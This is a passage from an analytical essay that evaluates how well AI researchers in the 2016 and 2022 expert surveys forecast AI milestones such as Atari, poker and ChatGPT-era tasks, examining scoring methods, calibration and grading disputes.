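A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who gives every task the same chance. Levermore estimated that the panel expected about nine of the 32 tasks to happen, or 28%. Giving every task 28% would have scored 0.22 on his grades, barely worse than the panel, and 0.23 with Atari counted as met, slightly better than the panel's 0.24. Levermore thought the researchers had a general sense of which areas would advance fastest, because randomly reassigning their forecasts among the tasks raised the score to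 0.31. He tried only one random assignment, and the average over all of them is 0.27. That is still worse than the panel's score, so the researchers did know something about the order, but their low forecasts were too low for them to benefit much from it.

The penalty for Atari also depends on which group of respondents is scored. The fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within ten years and no earlier figure. A commenter on the post suggested filling the gap with a constant yearly risk, $P(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}$, though they didn't find that assumption very realistic. For Atari, $\lambda=\ln 2/10$, which gives a 32% chance after 5.5 years, so an early success adds 0.47 to the score instead of 0.81. The assumption isn't needed at the ten-year mark, which passed in mid-2026, because both groups' medians are 50% there. Atari then adds 0.25 whether or not Agent57 met the milestone.

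### The calibration of the 2016 panel

Alexander's first impression of the 2016 forecasts was also favourable. He counted six tasks that came earlier than the panel's even-odds dates and six that came later, and took this to mean that the panel had no consistent bias.

That balance is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six early tasks had an even-odds date of 2026. A task with that date could not have turned out late by 2023, when Alexander was writing. Atari has the same date, so counting it as met would reveal little about bias, even though it would make the tally seven to six.

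He also checked how often the outcome fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates. He calls this a 90% confidence interval, but it covers only 80%, with a 10% chance on either side. He found one miss, Angry Birds, which the panel had been 90% sure AI would master by 2022. Atari would be a second miss, but because the result came too early: Agent57 arrived before the 10% date of 2021.

This second miss makes the panel look better calibrated. By 2023 the 10% date had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. If those dates were well chosen, about three of the 28 tasks should have arrived before them. Alexander's grades contain no clear case, although one task, reconstructing a scene from video, arrived in the same year as its 10% date. Atari would be the first clear case, and if no task had arrived early, the panel would probably have set its 10% dates too soon.

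The forecasts look worse when all the tasks are checked at one fixed date. Levermore's totals, about nine successes expected and ten achieved, are close only because two errors offset each other. His estimates imply about four successes among the 24 less likely tasks, where there were six, and about five among the eight likelier tasks, where there were four. Counting Atari as a success would raise the six to seven. If the tasks were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel would see six or more successes in the less likely group about one time in five, and seven or more about one time in ten. But language models accounted for several successes at once, so the tasks are not independent and even seven would be unremarkable.

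### Finished tasks in the 2022 survey

Alexander changed his mind about the researchers when he saw the 2022 answers. Commenting on Levermore's post, he called the new forecasts "total garbage" and suspected that the 2016 panel had done well by luck. In his essay, he counted nine tasks that arrived earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none that arrived on time or later. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the panel had given them a 10% chance of being done.

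The absence of late tasks is uninformative, because the earliest even-odds date in the survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. Eight arrivals before the 10% date is a more serious failure, since a well-calibrated panel should see only about three of 32 tasks arrive that early, however long one waits. But this figure combines errors about the future with errors about what AI had already done. Three of the nine tasks were finished before the survey opened: poker in 2019, and sorting new objects into classes and writing simple Python code in 2021. The panel's even-odds date was 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two. Atari, finished in 2020 on Grace's view and also dated 2027, would be a fourth. A finished task automatically falls outside the range unless the typical respondent enters zero for the 10% date, so these cases test whether people know what AI has already done.

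The other six milestones were achieved after the survey, so they do test foresight. Alexander uses five of them to answer the objection that asking about a finished task is a trick question. His judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, had achieved all five. The panel had expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. These tasks were still unfinished during the survey, so seeing them on the form could not have confused anyone, yet the answers were much like those for the finished tasks.

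This is good evidence that the panel underestimated language models, but it is less useful for explaining the Atari answers. Failing to foresee an unreleased product is a different mistake from not knowing about a two-year-old result, even if both lead people to write "5". The ChatGPT tasks also cannot rule out a stricter reading of the Atari question.

The grading is uncertain here too. Judging by the waits Alexander lists, one of the five ChatGPT tasks is learning to sort long lists, and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts strongly felt that language models don't count for that one. Alexander also marks two tasks, transcribing speech and the video reconstruction, as achieved for the 2016 panel but unmet for the 2022 panel. If he had counted them as achieved for the 2022 panel too, it would have had two more tasks that arrived early.

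Even poker, his clearest example of a finished task, is open to dispute. When Grace posted her Atari assessment on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that winning the World Series of Poker mostly means winning in person at tables of nine or ten, and that the bots probably needed "another level of improvement". Another pointed out that the bots did not try to exploit weak opponents, as a human professional would.

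Alexander attributes the two panels' different records to people choosing a wait that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the year. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The dates would not have moved if the survey year had no effect on the dates people predicted and they had learned nothing new. The median shift was three years. The poker date moved by eight years, the most of any task, and the Atari date by only one.

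By this measure Atari looks like one of the better forecasts. But a stable date is a good sign only if nothing important has happened in the meantime, and on Grace's reading the milestone had already been met. The expected wait fell from ten years to five, so the answers don't perfectly fit a fixed habit. They would fit a group that had seen some progress on Atari but missed the result that met the milestone.

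Levermore's reply to Alexander was milder. After a quick look at the data, he agreed that many of the forecasts looked bad and said that the researchers seemed "pretty poorly clued up on recent developments across the field". That description fits the Atari evidence better than the charge that they cannot forecast. It still counts against their forecasts, because anyone who extrapolates from an outdated picture of AI will tend to give dates that are too late. It is hard to say how far this affects their other answers, since a researcher can be unaware of Agent57 and still know how fast speech recognition is improving.

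### The survey authors' own doubts

Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, don't claim that the forecasts are accurate. They point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject experts often forecast poorly. They also see two signs that these respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked". On many questions the answers are so far apart that only a few can be near the truth, and small changes in wording produce large changes in the answers. In 2023, the typical forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 17 years away under the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away under the fixed-years framing.

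Neither argument involves checking forecasts against outcomes, so both hold however one grades the Atari milestone. Forecasts for tasks that are already finished provide a different kind of evidence. The wording of a question can double the number of years people forecast, but a forecast of zero years would stay at zero when doubled, so a multiplying effect cannot explain why people who thought the task was done would forecast it five years away.

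Grace and colleagues also offer the partial defence that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. That works when some people guess too high and others too low. For a task that is already finished, the right answer is zero years and nobody can enter less than zero, so every wrong guess is too high and averaging cannot remove the error.
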